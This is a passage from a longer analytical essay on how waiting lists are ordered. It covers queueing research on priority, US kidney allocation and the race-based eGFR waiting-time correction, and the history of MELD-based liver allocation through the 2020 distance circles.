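Argon and Ziya (2009), in *Priority Assignment Under Imperfect Information on Customer Type Identities*, study a queue with two types of customer that the server cannot tell apart with certainty. Each customer has a signal, which in most of the paper equals the probability of belonging to the type that should go first. If harm grows in proportion to waiting, serving the customer with the highest signal first causes less harm than any system with a fixed number of priority tiers, and adding tiers reduces the harm. This favours a continuous score over tiers, since customers with probabilities of 51% and 95% can be placed in the same tier.

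The result holds only if the signals are well calibrated, so it does not cover a model that is overconfident about some group of patients. An older proposal requires less precision. *Priority Assignment in Waiting-Line Problems Under Conditions of Misclassification* (van der Zee and Theil, 1961) recommends a middle priority group for customers whom nobody can classify with confidence.

Sorting also takes time. *When to Triage in Service Systems with Hidden Customer Class Identities?* (Sun, Argon and Ziya, 2022) models a single server who both sorts and treats, as when a radiologist looks through a pile of scans before deciding which to read first. Suppose half the patients are urgent, an hour's wait does ten times as much harm to an urgent patient as to a routine one, and treatment takes 20 minutes. By the paper's formula, sorting with 90% accuracy is never worthwhile if it takes more than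 about six and a half minutes per patient. At 60% accuracy, the limit is just over a minute and a half.

Sun and colleagues also find that sorting everyone beats sorting nobody only when the server, such as a doctor, is moderately busy. In a quiet period nobody waits long enough for the order to matter much, and in a very busy one sorting takes time needed for treatment. A doctor who could treat three patients an hour can treat only 2.6 if she spends three extra minutes sorting each one, so if 2.8 arrive every hour, sorting makes the queue grow without limit. The model assumes that the harm from waiting grows in proportion to the wait and that the server can interrupt a task, although the main findings held in simulations without interruption. The finding is not an argument against having a nurse sort patients on arrival at an emergency department, which Sun and colleagues consider plainly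 necessary.

### When waiting does increasing harm

The case for strict priority weakens if each extra hour of waiting does more harm than the last. Ouyang and colleagues analyse harm that rises with the square of the wait, again for a single server and random arrivals, and find that first-come order can then work better than giving either type strict priority. This is because strict priority leaves some people with very long waits, which add heavily to the total harm when it rises this way.

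Their formula for a service close to full capacity gives the difference in urgency needed to justify strict priority. If all patients take equally long to treat and a fifth of them are urgent, a given wait must do an urgent patient more than 2.25 times as much harm as a routine one. The threshold rises to three times if half are urgent and six times if four-fifths are, because priority is worth less when most of the queue has it. The continuous signal also loses its advantage when harm grows faster as the wait lengthens. In simulations by Argon and Ziya where harm grew with the square of the wait, serving the highest signal first performed poorly, and two tiers did better.

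Accumulating priority is a compromise between urgency and first-come order. Patients earn points for every hour they wait, and urgent patients earn them faster. In the version that *Machine learning-based patient selection in an emergency department* (2022) describes, each class has a fixed rate, and a doctor who becomes available takes the patient with the most points. If urgent patients earn 3 points an hour and routine patients 1, a routine patient who has waited six hours outranks an urgent one who has waited less than two. An urgent patient who arrives four hours after a routine one has the same number of points after waiting two hours, and more after that.

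A generalised cμ rule gives a theoretical reason to rank patients this way. It ranks them by μ times the harm that a little more waiting would do at that moment. If total harm rises with the square of the wait, this quantity rises in proportion to the wait, as accumulating points do. But researchers have mostly used accumulating priority to study waiting times, and *LookAhead* (2026) notes that its goal is not to minimise a cost. A ratio of 3 to 1 is therefore a policy choice unless someone has measured how harm grows.

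For some conditions, harm rises suddenly at a deadline, as when a treatment works only in the first four hours. *Improving Upon the generalized c-mu rule* (2025) shows that the generalised rule gives such cases priority only after they have missed the deadline, because until then a little more waiting appears to do no harm.

### Accumulating points, strict tiers and tie-breakers

Accumulating priority protects urgent patients poorly when a service is overloaded. The average waits below come from the formulas in *Static vs accumulating priorities in healthcare queues under heavy loads* (Oz, Shneer and Ziedins, 2020). They assume one doctor, consultations averaging 20 minutes, and equal numbers of urgent, intermediate and routine patients, who earn 3, 2 and 1 priority points respectively for each hour they wait.

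| Share of the doctor's time in use | Rule | Urgent | Intermediate | Routine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | First-come order | 47 min | 47 min | 47 min |
| 70% | Accumulating priority | 33 min | 42 min | 64 min |
| 70% | Strict tiers | 18 min | 34 min | 88 min |
| 99% | First-come order | 33 hours | 33 hours | 33 hours |
| 99% | Accumulating priority | 18 hours | 27 hours | 54 hours |
| 99% | Strict tiers | 30 min | 87 min | 97 hours |

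At 70% utilization, accumulating priority shortens urgent waits without making routine patients wait much longer. At 99%, routine patients who have waited for days have so many points that a new urgent patient cannot overtake them for hours. Strict tiers keep the urgent wait at half an hour, and routine patients bear nearly all the delay. These figures are long-run averages that assume nobody leaves before being treated, so a real department would rarely reach the largest of them, but the ratio between urgent and routine waits still matters during a surge.

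Oz and colleagues propose a mixture in which patients in the higher classes are ranked by accumulated points, and patients in the lowest class wait until no higher-class patients are left. A department could also use accumulating priority on ordinary days and switch to strict tiers when demand jumps.

Strict tiers also fail if nobody updates them. *Waiting time analysis in a finite-capacity multi-server systems with dynamic priorities* (2026) models hospital beds and finds that changing the priority weights may not get a bed in time for patients who deteriorate while staff still class them as less urgent. A routine label given on arrival can be badly out of date ten hours later. Accumulating priority would at least move such a patient up the queue, though only as fast as any other routine patient.

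Waiting time has the least influence when it only breaks ties within a tier, which is largely how the US heart rules use it. According to *Policy Optimization for Dynamic Heart Transplant Allocation* (2025), the rules sort adult candidates into 68 tiers by medical status, blood type and distance from the donor, then rank them within each tier mostly by waiting time. The more finely a committee divides the tiers, the fewer ties are left for waiting time to break.

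## Kidneys: a system in which waiting time still leads

When the kidneys fail, a patient can live for years on dialysis, a treatment that clears waste from the blood. No comparable treatment exists for liver failure. Howell (2023), in *6 Month Waiting Time Modification/ 1 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*, counted between 4.1 and 5.4 deaths per 100 patient-years on the US kidney list in the year to July 2023, depending on racial group. The risk of death over 90 days was therefore just over 1%, compared with 70% for Owen. The count excludes deaths that occurred more than 14 days after a patient left the list.

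Waiting still does harm, since at five deaths per 100 patient-years more than a fifth of candidates would die within five years. But the risk builds up slowly, so even a frail candidate and a robust one differ little in their risk of dying over a few weeks. When candidates are about equally urgent, the two-patient rule favours the one who would gain more from a transplant, whereas US kidney policy mostly goes by waiting time.

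*Kidney, Pancreas and Liver Allocation and Distribution in the United States* (Smith, Biggins and colleagues, 2012) describes an early kidney allocation system that depended heavily on how closely the tissue types of donor and recipient matched. Better drugs against rejection made close matching less important, and waiting time took its place. OPTN dropped one set of matching points in 1995 and another in 2003. The 2003 change was meant to help minority patients, who were less likely to match the available donors. It narrowed the racial gap in transplant rates without shortening the life of the transplanted kidneys.

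### The ranking step by step

The order of candidates depends first on the kidney. The Kidney Donor Profile Index (KDPI) ranks each donated kidney from 0% to 100%, with lower percentages for kidneys likely to last longer. OPTN's *Addressing Medically Urgent Candidates in the New Kidney Allocation System* gives a separate order of priority tiers for each of four KDPI bands. The table shows the main tiers down to ordinary local candidates. "Nearby" means within 250 nautical miles of the donor hospital.

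| Tier | KDPI 0–20% | KDPI 21–34% | KDPI 35–85% | KDPI 86–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hardest to match | Hardest to match | Hardest to match | Hardest to match |
| 2 | Nearby past living donors | Nearby past living donors | Nearby past living donors | Nearby medically urgent |
| 3 | Nearby children | Nearby children | Nearby medically urgent | Very hard to match |
| 4 | Nearby medically urgent | Nearby medically urgent | Very hard to match | Perfect tissue match |
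| 5 | Very hard to match | Very hard to match | Perfect tissue match | Nearby safety net |
| 6 | Perfect tissue match | Perfect tissue match | Nearby safety net | Other nearby candidates |
| 7 | Nearby, longest expected survival | Nearby safety net | Other nearby candidates | |
| 8 | Other nearby candidates | Other nearby candidates | | |

Hard-to-match candidates have antibodies that would attack most donated kidneys. A candidate who is incompatible with 99% of donors may wait years for another offer after missing one, while the next person on the list will probably get another offer soon. These patients get priority because they have so few chances at a transplant, even if they are in no immediate danger.

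Children get high priority for the 35% of kidneys expected to last longest because a long wait can damage their growth and development, according to a patient brochure from Erlanger (2019), a Tennessee hospital system. Past living donors are people who gave an organ and now need a kidney. The safety net covers certain patients who have already received another organ, such as a liver.

The medical-urgency tier covers only candidates at imminent risk of death because they have lost, or are about to lose, every way of receiving dialysis. The hospital must send supporting documents to the OPTN within seven business days, and the kidney committee reviews every use of the tier each quarter. Before March 2021 there was no national definition of medical urgency. A local doctor could award urgency points by judgement, but the points did not count for kidneys offered regionally or nationally.

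The fifth of kidneys expected to last longest are offered first to the fifth of adults expected to live longest after a transplant. A kidney that could work for twenty years is partly wasted on someone likely to live for eight, and a thirty-year-old who gets a short-lasting kidney will need another. The survival estimate uses age, diabetes, previous transplants and time on dialysis. Years on dialysis move a candidate up within a tier, but they also lower the survival estimate and can push the candidate out of the favoured fifth.

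Within each tier, candidates rank by points. Each year of waiting earns one point, with smaller adjustments for factors such as tissue match and distance. Under the rules Smith and colleagues described, a candidate incompatible with at least 80% of donors got a flat four points, equal to four years of waiting. The current system, in force since December 2014, replaced the flat award with a sliding scale. An adult with none of the special features in the table falls into the last tier, where waiting time largely determines the order.

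### Where the clock starts

Waiting time therefore needs an exact start date. OPTN measures kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of blood the kidneys filter per minute, which is around 100 millilitres in a healthy young adult. Howell quotes the rule for adults, whose clock starts on the earliest of three dates:

- the day they join the list, if their GFR is already 20 or less
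- the day after joining on which it falls to 20
- the day they began regular dialysis, even if that was before they joined

A child's clock starts on joining the list, whatever the kidney function, or at the start of dialysis if that came first.

Three hypothetical adults are on the kidney waiting list in January 2026. Grace's GFR fell to 20 in January 2018. She started dialysis in January 2020 but didn't join the list until January 2024. Henry's GFR fell to 20 in January 2017, he joined in January 2021, and he has never needed dialysis. Irene joined in January 2020 with a GFR of 24, which fell to 20 in January 2022, and she isn't on dialysis either.

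| Clock starts | Grace | Henry | Irene |
|---|---|---|---|
| On joining the list | 2 years | 5 years | 6 years |
| Once on the list with GFR at 20 or on dialysis (1998–2014 rule) | 2 years | 5 years | 4 years |
| Current rule | 6 years | 5 years | 4 years |
| When GFR first fell to 20 | 8 years | 9 years | 4 years |
| At the start of dialysis only | 6 years | none | none |

Each of the first three clocks puts a different person first, though all of them are first-come order.

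The 2014 change removed much of the lasting penalty for late listing, which helped people like Grace, who reached a transplant centre late. Late listing is common among Black patients. By Howell's figures, 74% of the Black candidates who joined the list in the year to July 2022 had already started dialysis. *Race, Age, and Kidney Transplant Waitlisting Among Patients Receiving Incident Dialysis* followed people whose kidneys failed between 2015 and 2019. About a fifth of both Black and white patients eventually joined the list, but Black patients joined at a 14% lower rate at any given time.

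Backdating does not help patients who are never listed. In the same study, 41% of Black patients and 30% of white patients died before being listed. *Sociodemographic Disparities in Adults with Kidney Failure* pooled seven studies and found that Black patients' odds of joining the list were 20% lower than white patients'. Their odds of a transplant before dialysis were less than half as high. Part of the obstacle is hospitals' discretion over whom to list. ABC News reports that one centre may accept a patient whom another refuses.

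Some people support the option in the last row of the table because of that gap in early transplants. The National Academies recommended in 2022 that waiting time before dialysis no longer count, according to kidney committee minutes published by OPTN (2025). Henry and Irene would then lose all their credit. Schold, Huml, Husain and Mohan objected in 2023 that transplants before dialysis bring fewer complications, lower mortality and longer-lasting kidneys, and that policymakers should address the disparity in other ways. The committee raised the question again in July 2025 but did not include it among the projects it emphasized.

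### The equation inside the clock

Doctors usually estimate GFR from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. In 1999 researchers modified a standard equation to adjust Black patients' results. They relied on a few studies with small numbers of Black participants, who had higher creatinine levels, and attributed the difference to greater muscle mass. According to HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*, the race-based equations raised Black patients' estimates by about 16% to 18%.

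A 17% increase turned a Black patient's estimate of 20 into 23.4, so the patient qualified only once the unadjusted figure fell to about 17. For someone losing two points a year, waiting time began almost a year and a half late. The inflated estimates also delayed diagnosis and referral, so some patients lost time before they saw a transplant team.

Two professional societies recommended a race-free equation for estimating kidney function in 2021, and OPTN banned race-based estimates from its own rules in July 2022. As *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* points out, the ban did not help Black patients who were already on the list. OPTN's board voted unanimously that December to restore the waiting time they had lost. According to OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*, hospitals had a year from 5 January 2023 to tell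 candidates about the change, search old medical records, and send OPTN the evidence for an earlier start date.

Progress was slow at first. By July 2023, only 12 of 232 kidney programmes had certified that they had completed the work, although OPTN had already processed 6,103 corrections to waiting times. The largest correction was 16.4 years.

"Wait Time Modifications for Black Transplant Candidates Affected by Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation" (Khazanchi et al., *JAMA Internal Medicine*, March 2026) is the main evaluation. It uses an interrupted time series, which fits the trend before a policy and tests whether the level or slope changes afterwards. The data covered 181,314 candidates, 31% of them Black (HealthDay, 2026). By June 2025, 21,119 people had received a total of 51,061 years of waiting time, with a median of 1.7 years each. The transplant rate among Black candidates rose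 by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began. Among all other candidates it rose by 0.6, which was not statistically significant.

HCPLive also reported that transplants from deceased donors increased among Black candidates, both before and after the start of dialysis, while transplants from living donors did not change significantly. This fits the mechanism, because living-donor transplants do not depend on a place in the match run.

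Other candidates did not visibly lose transplants. L. Ebony Boulware of Wake Forest University, who wrote a commentary on the study, took this as a sign that the policy had not harmed them. That inference needs some care, because reordering a list does not create kidneys. If the policy had only moved kidneys between groups, a gain of 5.3 per 1,000 for Black candidates would have lowered the others' rate by about 2.4 per 1,000. But the supply was growing. Howell counted about 10% more kidney transplants in the year after the July 2022 ban than in the year before it. Other patients may therefore have kept their old rate but missed a small increase they would otherwise have had. Fairness can justify that loss, since the credited patients should have been ahead all along.

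After the initial jump, the rate among Black candidates fell by 0.10 transplants per 1,000 listings a month. It fell at the same pace among everyone else, so the decline does not show that Black patients lost ground again. Pranav Garimella of the American Kidney Fund told HCPLive that the policy made up for a historical wrong, and that getting patients onto the list remains the challenge. A one-time correction can help people already waiting, but it can't keep raising the transplant rate once they have received it.

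By June 2025, 7,484 of the credited candidates had received a kidney, but many Black candidates had received no credit. Khazanchi told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test*, 2026) that he was surprised that fewer than one in three had received it. (The totals in HealthDay imply about 37%, presumably because the two figures use different denominators.) Some patients had no earlier tests because nobody diagnosed their disease until their kidneys failed. He also suspected that some centres had more resources for tracing old records. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that, of 274 eligible patients at one hospital, 109 received time and 104 lacked the laboratory records they needed. Patients who had seen few doctors had few records to submit, so the remedy partly reproduced the inequality in access to care that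 it was meant to offset.

Even first-come order relied on medical prediction in the kidney system, because patients' start dates depended on an equation. The equation's error went unnoticed in the start dates of thousands of patients. Expected-survival scores have a similar weakness. The donor index included race until a revised version removed it in October 2024, according to OPTN's *Policies*.

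### Expected survival and the stalled reform

OPTN has considered giving expected survival a much larger role. One proposal from the 2000s would have ranked candidates largely by life years from transplant (LYFT), the extra years each person could expect to gain. Its supporters wanted more years of life from the same number of kidneys. Critics objected that it would move kidneys from older patients to younger ones, and OPTN did not adopt it. In 2011 the kidney committee suggested favouring candidates within 15 years of the donor's age for most kidneys, but dropped this after complaints of age discrimination. OPTN kept the rule that matches the top fifth of kidneys to the top fifth of candidates, which does not apply survival matching to the other four-fifths of kidneys.

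The argument resumed when OPTN began planning to replace the kidney tiers with a composite score, a reform it calls continuous distribution. In comments collected in OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (2025), one participant said the plan closely resembled LYFT, which the transplant community had already rejected. OPTN was also asked whether small differences in score were meaningful, or whether candidates with similar scores should be grouped together. The committee had discussed wider survival matching but decided to keep the 20% rule because it doubted that the donor and survival scores were accurate enough across their whole range, and worried about candidates in the middle.

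Another idea before the committee, "waiting time inversion", would offer hard-to-place kidneys first to people who have waited less. Candidates near the top of the list receive many offers, so they can more easily turn such a kidney down. After years on dialysis, they may also be less suited to a medically complex one. If the change meant fewer kidneys went unused, some long-waiting patients could gain too.

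None of this is close to taking effect. In July 2025 HRSA halted new work on continuous distribution until OPTN dealt with organs placed outside the ranking. *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?* (Yu, 2026) reports 4,595 such kidneys in 2024. Committee members were frustrated by the halt, and one argued that the two efforts could proceed at the same time. In January 2026 HRSA and the OPTN board were reviewing three draft proposals on out-of-sequence placement, and the working group was still active in March, according to board minutes (OPTN, 2026).

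## US livers: replacing waiting time with a measured risk of death

Liver failure has no equivalent of dialysis, yet American hospitals at first ranked liver patients much as they ranked kidney patients. According to Merion, Sharma and colleagues (2011) in *Evidence-based development of liver allocation*, each transplant programme set its own criteria before 1984 and generally offered a liver to whoever had waited longest. The first national liver policy, which HRSA's *Liver Timeline* dates to 1987, gave points for urgency, blood group, logistics and waiting time. A measured risk of death did not replace waiting time until 2002, after a political fight over federal power.

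### Four categories and a queue

The early national rules used a patient's location as a sign of urgency. Patients with emergencies such as sudden liver failure came first, followed by those in intensive care, other inpatients and people living at home. Each category covered a very wide range of illness, and waiting time largely set the order within it. Some hospitals admitted patients to intensive care just to raise their priority.

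In 1998 OPTN largely replaced location with the Child-Turcotte-Pugh score, which surgeons had devised to judge the risk of operating on people with cirrhosis (scarring of the liver). The score gives one to three points for each of five signs. Three are blood test results, and the other two, fluid in the abdomen and confusion caused by liver failure, depend partly on a doctor's judgement. The categories below come from *Organ Procurement and Transplantation* (1999), an Institute of Medicine study commissioned by Congress.

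| Category | Main criteria for adults | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Status 1 | Sudden liver failure or a failed new transplant, with less than 7 days to live | 3–4 days |
| Status 2A | Chronic liver failure in intensive care, with less than 7 days to live | 40–70 days for status 2 as a whole |
| Status 2B | Score of 10 or more, or 7 or more with a serious complication | |
| Status 3 | Score of 7 or more | 100–400 days |

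Suppose Martin has cirrhosis with no serious complications. His bilirubin, a waste pigment that the liver clears, is 4 milligrams per decilitre, which gives him the maximum three points. He gets two points for slow clotting, two for a low level of the protein albumin, two for abdominal fluid that drugs keep under control, and one because he is not confused. His total of ten puts him in status 2B. A doctor who saw no fluid would have given him nine points and placed him in status 3, behind every 2B patient in the area. If his bilirubin rose from 4 to 20, his score would not change.

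Within each category, the patient who had waited longest received ten points, and the others received fewer according to their place in the queue. Under the 1999 policy that the Institute of Medicine reprinted, a patient also received ten points for having the same blood type as the donor, or five for having a compatible one. Nothing else in the formula distinguished a patient who was barely ill enough for status 2B from one who was close to status 2A.

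Freeman and colleagues, reporting for UNOS in 2004, found "virtually no relation between waiting time and mortality" within each category. *Liver allocation in Eurotransplant*, a history of the system that Germany, the Netherlands and several neighbouring countries share, credits this finding with starting the search for a better score. The finding also removed the main medical defence of the queue, which is that patients decline after joining the list, so those who have waited longest are the sickest. John and Millum's moral defence of the queue did not apply either, because it requires candidates with similar prospects.

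Ranking patients by waiting time also gave hospitals a reason to list them early. According to the Institute of Medicine, the US liver list grew from 616 registrations at the end of 1988 to 12,056 ten years later, while the kidney list only tripled. Much of this growth probably came from better surgery, which made more people suitable for a transplant. But the European list also grew tenfold between 1991 and 2006, and *Liver allocation in Eurotransplant* attributes part of that growth to a system dominated by waiting time.

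### The fight over the federal rule

The health department's 1998 rule was aimed mainly at livers and would have ranked patients by need wherever they lived. Under the existing system, every category of local patient came first, so a fairly stable status 3 patient could receive a liver while a status 1 patient in the next area had days to live. The department argued that this was unfair and cited large regional differences in median waiting time.

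Opponents predicted that small transplant centres would close, that costs would rise, and that donations would fall if organs left their area. Some said the department had no legal authority to review OPTN's policies in this way. Wisconsin, Louisiana and several other states passed laws favouring local patients, and opponents sued the health secretary. In October 1998 Congress suspended the rule for a year and asked the Institute of Medicine to study it.

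The institute's committee analysed about 68,000 records, one for each change in a patient's status between 1995 and early 1999. Its chapter *Analysis of Waiting Times* estimates the chances of transplant and of death separately within each urgency category. More than half the people waiting at any time were in the least urgent category, so the median wait mostly measured how early hospitals listed patients who were not very ill. After adjustment for age, blood type and other factors, the local area accounted for less than 5% of the variation in transplant rates in status 1, about 13% in status 2B and 35% in status 3. Death rates hardly varied by area in any category.

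The department had therefore relied on a poor statistic, but the committee still supported its main aim. Areas with larger populations transplanted fewer status 3 patients, without more deaths among those patients. The committee recommended sharing livers across areas of at least nine million people so that more would go to urgent patients. It found little or no evidence that wider sharing would reduce donation.

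The committee also recommended that waiting time stop counting in statuses 2B and 3. The longer patients had been in either status, the less likely they were to die or to get a transplant. Many who stayed on the list were stable, and some had probably joined early to build up waiting time. In statuses 1 and 2A, by contrast, waiting times varied little from one area to another, so the committee concluded that waiting time was still an appropriate criterion there, alongside medical ones.

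This evidence bears on Brock's objection that a sickest-first rule merely favours people whose crisis comes early. The committee concluded that many less urgent patients would live a long time with chronic liver disease and never become urgent. Giving a liver to someone in crisis therefore did not always leave a healthier patient to face the same crisis later.

HRSA's *Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network; Final Rule* (1999) draws heavily on the committee's report. The department created an independent advisory committee on transplantation. It also explained that "most medically urgent" meant urgent patients whom a transplant could still help, which answered the complaint that the rule would waste livers on the dying. The regulation, which took effect in March 2000, required OPTN to rank patients by objective medical criteria and to keep where a patient lives or is listed from being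 a major factor in access.

### A score from three blood tests

UNOS's liver committee now needed a measure of urgency. Wiesner, McDiarmid and colleagues (2001), in *MELD and PELD*, describe what its members wanted: a few objective and readily available measurements that would predict death in patients with many kinds of liver disease. They chose a model from the Mayo Clinic, built on only 231 patients who had undergone a procedure to relieve high pressure in the veins around the liver. Later studies showed that it also predicted three-month survival in other patients with cirrhosis. The score, called the Model for End-stage Liver Disease (MELD), came into use in February 2002:

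MELD = 3.78 ln(bilirubin) + 11.20 ln(INR) + 9.57 ln(creatinine) + 6.43

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Bilirubin rises when the liver fails to clear it. The international normalized ratio (INR) measures how slowly blood clots, and it rises because a failing liver makes less clotting protein. Creatinine rises as the kidneys fail, which often happens in advanced liver disease.

Martin has a bilirubin of 4, an INR of 1.8 and a creatinine of 1.5. His score is 5.2 + 6.6 + 3.9 + 6.4, which rounds to 22. If his bilirubin rose to 20, he would now score 28, but he would have gained nothing under the old system. Because the formula uses logarithms, doubling a measurement adds the same number of points whatever its starting value: 2.6 for bilirubin, 6.6 for creatinine and 7.8 for INR.

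Under limits added by OPTN, the formula treats any measurement below 1 as 1, which prevents negative scores, and any creatinine above 4 as 4. It also uses a creatinine of 4 for patients who have recently had dialysis. Scores run from 6 to 40. Merion and colleagues call these limits arbitrary and note that patients whose uncapped score exceeds 40 die at a higher rate than those at exactly 40.

OPTN dropped the cause of the liver disease from the original Mayo model because doctors can disagree about the cause and it added little accuracy. Ahearn (2016), in *Ethical Dilemmas in Liver Transplant Organ Allocation*, counts the score's objectivity as a practical advantage, since others can verify a blood test. But the three tests do not detect every danger. Patients with liver cancer, for example, receive extra points because a tumour can spread while the liver still works well.

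Waiting time kept a very small role. According to slides published by PSC Partners, a patient organisation, it broke ties between patients with the same score and blood type. OPTN rounds the scores, so Martin at 22.1 would tie with a patient at 21.6, and whoever had waited longer would go first. Patients with sudden liver failure still ranked above those with any MELD score, and livers still went to local patients first.

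### How well the score predicts death

Researchers usually measure a score's ranking ability with the c-statistic. This is roughly the probability that, of two patients, the one who dies first had the higher score, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Merion and colleagues report that in early tests of three-month mortality, MELD scored 0.87 for hospital patients and 0.80 for outpatients with most types of liver disease. It scored only 0.64 in predicting overall deaths among 38,899 people on the transplant list.

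The score has also become less accurate. *Evolution of liver transplant organ allocation policy* (Polyak, Kuo and Sundaram, 2021) cites a finding by Godfrey and colleagues that its concordance with 90-day mortality fell from 0.80 in 2003 to 0.70 in 2015. Hepatitis C had become less common among candidates, while alcohol-related and fatty liver disease, for which MELD works less well, had become more common. In the earlier two-patient model, the gain over first-come order is proportional to p − 0.5, so a fall in p from 0.80 to 0.70 reduces that gain by a third.

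The score greatly underestimates some patients' risk of death. In acute-on-chronic liver failure, a patient with long-standing liver disease suddenly deteriorates and other organs begin to fail. When three or more organs fail, about 80% of patients die within 28 days without a transplant. Polyak and colleagues cite a study in which such patients with scores below 25 died on the list at a higher rate than patients without the syndrome whose scores exceeded 35, even though a strict ranking by score gives the second group priority.

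### Deaths before and after 2002

Merion and colleagues report that waiting-list mortality fell by 3.5% after the switch to MELD, and that transplant rates rose across demographic groups. New registrations fell by 12%, mostly because fewer people with MELD scores below 10 joined. This drop is consistent with hospitals having previously listed stable patients to build up waiting time.

These comparisons have no control group that kept the old rules, so other changes could explain part of the result. For instance, *Liver and intestine transplantation* (2004) reports that adult transplants from living donors fell by more than 30% in 2002, which presumably left more patients dependent on the waiting list.

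A larger study by Austin, Pinson and colleagues at Vanderbilt University, publicised by the university's medical centre (VUMC, 2007), examined 60,392 people on the list. Deaths first rose, from about 11 to about 13 per 1,000 registrants a month, and then fell. The early rise may partly reflect a change in who was on the list. If a list loses 12% of its members, all at almost no risk of dying, its death rate rises from 11 to 12.5 per 1,000 even though no more people die. But the existing list could shrink only gradually, so this cannot easily explain a sudden jump.

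A modest improvement is plausible. A new ranking rule reduces deaths mainly by moving livers away from patients who would have survived without one. The Institute of Medicine had found many such patients in status 3, but status 3 patients already came last within each area.

Early survival of both patients and transplanted livers stayed the same in the first years after 2002, although more livers went to people with high scores. This is reassuring, because critics had feared that sicker recipients would do badly after surgery, but early survival does not show how many years of life each liver produced.

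### Patients too well to benefit

For the least ill patients, surgery could do more harm than waiting. Merion led the main study of this question, *The survival benefit of liver transplantation* (2005), which covered 12,996 adults who joined the waiting list between 2001 and 2003. It compared death rates after a transplant with those of similar candidates who were still waiting. Recipients had a 79% lower risk of death overall and a 96% lower risk at a MELD score of 40, but patients with scores below 15 died at a higher rate with a transplant than without one.

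That last result depended on follow-up of no more than a year after surgery. Many deaths after a transplant happen early, because of the operation and its complications, whereas the risk of waiting is spread over time. Suppose 8% of low-score patients die in the first year after surgery and 2% a year after that, while 6% a year die without a transplant. After one year, 92% of recipients and 94% of the others are alive. After two years, 90% of recipients and 88% of the others are alive, and surgery has become the better choice. Later studies with longer follow-up found more favourable results for transplants at each MELD level.

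OPTN acted on the early finding in 2005, when it began requiring procurement organizations to offer livers to patients across the whole region with scores of 15 or more before offering them to local patients below 15. Transplants in patients below 15 fell by 36%, according to *Update on Organ Allocation and Liver Transplantation* (Sandhu and Goldberg, 2025). Both urgency and benefit favored giving these patients lower priority, since they had little immediate risk of death and, at least in the short run, little to gain from a transplant. The two aims can conflict when choosing between two patients with scores in the thirties, because MELD does not estimate how long either would live after the operation.

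### Why women ranked too low

The body produces creatinine mainly in muscle. People with less muscle have less creatinine in their blood, so a creatinine test makes their kidneys look healthier than they are. Women have less muscle than men on average, and Sandhu and Goldberg report that women received up to 2.4 fewer MELD points than men with similar kidney function. Men whose muscles have wasted, which is common in advanced cirrhosis, can lose points in the same way.

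Suppose Nora's liver and kidneys work as well as Martin's, but her creatinine is lower, at 1.2, because she has less muscle. Under the original formula she scores 20 and he scores 22, so he gets the next suitable liver even if she has waited far longer. Creatinine was a poor basis for such a large difference. In the study of 38,899 candidates, patients with low creatinine were more likely to die than those with the same MELD score but high creatinine.

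OPTN added blood sodium to the score in 2016, because low sodium predicts death in cirrhosis, but this left the creatinine problem in place. In 2021 Kim and colleagues published MELD 3.0, which OPTN adopted in July 2023. With sodium written as Na, the formula is:

MELD 3.0 = 6 + 4.56 ln(bilirubin) + 9.09 ln(INR) + 11.14 ln(creatinine) + 0.82 (137 − Na) − 0.24 (137 − Na) ln(bilirubin) + 1.85 (3.5 − albumin) − 1.83 (3.5 − albumin) ln(creatinine) + 1.33 for women

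The new formula adds points for low albumin, a protein that the liver makes, and lowers the creatinine limit from 4 to 3. The two negative terms reduce the weight of bilirubin when sodium is low, and of creatinine when albumin is low. If Martin and Nora both have normal sodium and an albumin of 3.0, he now scores 23 and she scores 22. Before rounding, the gap shrinks from 2.1 points to just under one. Every woman gets the same 1.33 points, which is too few for women with very little muscle and too many for those with a lot, and men with muscle wasting get no adjustment.

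A year after banning the race adjustment in estimates of kidney function, OPTN added a sex adjustment to the liver score. In both cases, the question was whether the formula misestimated how sick patients in a particular group were.

In tests on past data, MELD 3.0 moved nearly 9% of candidates into a higher MELD tier, and a simulation predicted fewer deaths on the waiting list than under the previous score. The main measured result Sandhu and Goldberg give is that women's transplant rate rose significantly in a three-month analysis after the change. Three months is too short to establish whether fewer women die waiting.

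The score also cannot correct for body size. Many donated livers are too large for a small patient, and women on the list were about 15 centimetres shorter than men in a 2020 study. Candidates shorter than 166 centimetres, who included 72% of the women, had a significantly higher risk of dying on the list. Sandhu and Goldberg discuss offering livers from child donors to women first, which would help more directly than extra points.

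### Distance and the 2018 lawsuit

MELD determined the order of patients within the same area, but geography could still override it. In 2010 OPTN gave status 1 patients priority across their region, and in 2013 it extended this to patients with scores of 35 or more, whose risk of death on the waiting list was similar. Polyak and colleagues report that a year later, deaths on the list among patients with scores above 30 had fallen by 30%, although survival after transplant had worsened in two regions. The median score at which patients received a liver still varied by as much as 12 points between regions.

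In July 2018 six patients in New York, Massachusetts and California sued HRSA to end the use of local boundaries. OPTN approved a system of distance circles that year and introduced it on 4 February 2020. Status 1 patients within 500 nautical miles of the donor hospital now come first. Patients with scores of 37 or more come next, starting with those within 150 miles, then 250, then 500. The same three circles are then used for scores of 33 to 36, followed by 29 to 32 and 15 to 28. A patient with a score of 37 who is 490 miles away therefore outranks one with a score of 36 in the donor's own hospital.

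Tanaka and colleagues studied 10,486 adults in the most urgent groups, those with acute liver failure or scores of at least 37 (reported in Healio, 2025). After the change, fewer died or became too sick for surgery and more received transplants, but the effect depended on how many people lived around the transplant centre. The first years of the circles coincided with the COVID-19 pandemic, which makes before-and-after comparisons less reliable.

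OPTN's two-year review found that differences in median score between areas had narrowed by much less than simulations predicted, and the change was not statistically significant. More livers went unused. One-year survival after transplant was 93.1%, compared with 93.5% before, a difference that could be due to chance. Livers travelled farther and spent longer in cold storage. At one centre, the average cost of obtaining a liver rose by 16% per accepted donor. Sandhu and Goldberg cite a 2024 study in which centres in poorer states, and centres that treated more patients from racial minorities, had significantly higher costs for imported livers and wasted trips despite performing fewer transplants.

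## UK livers: ranking by expected benefit instead of urgency alone

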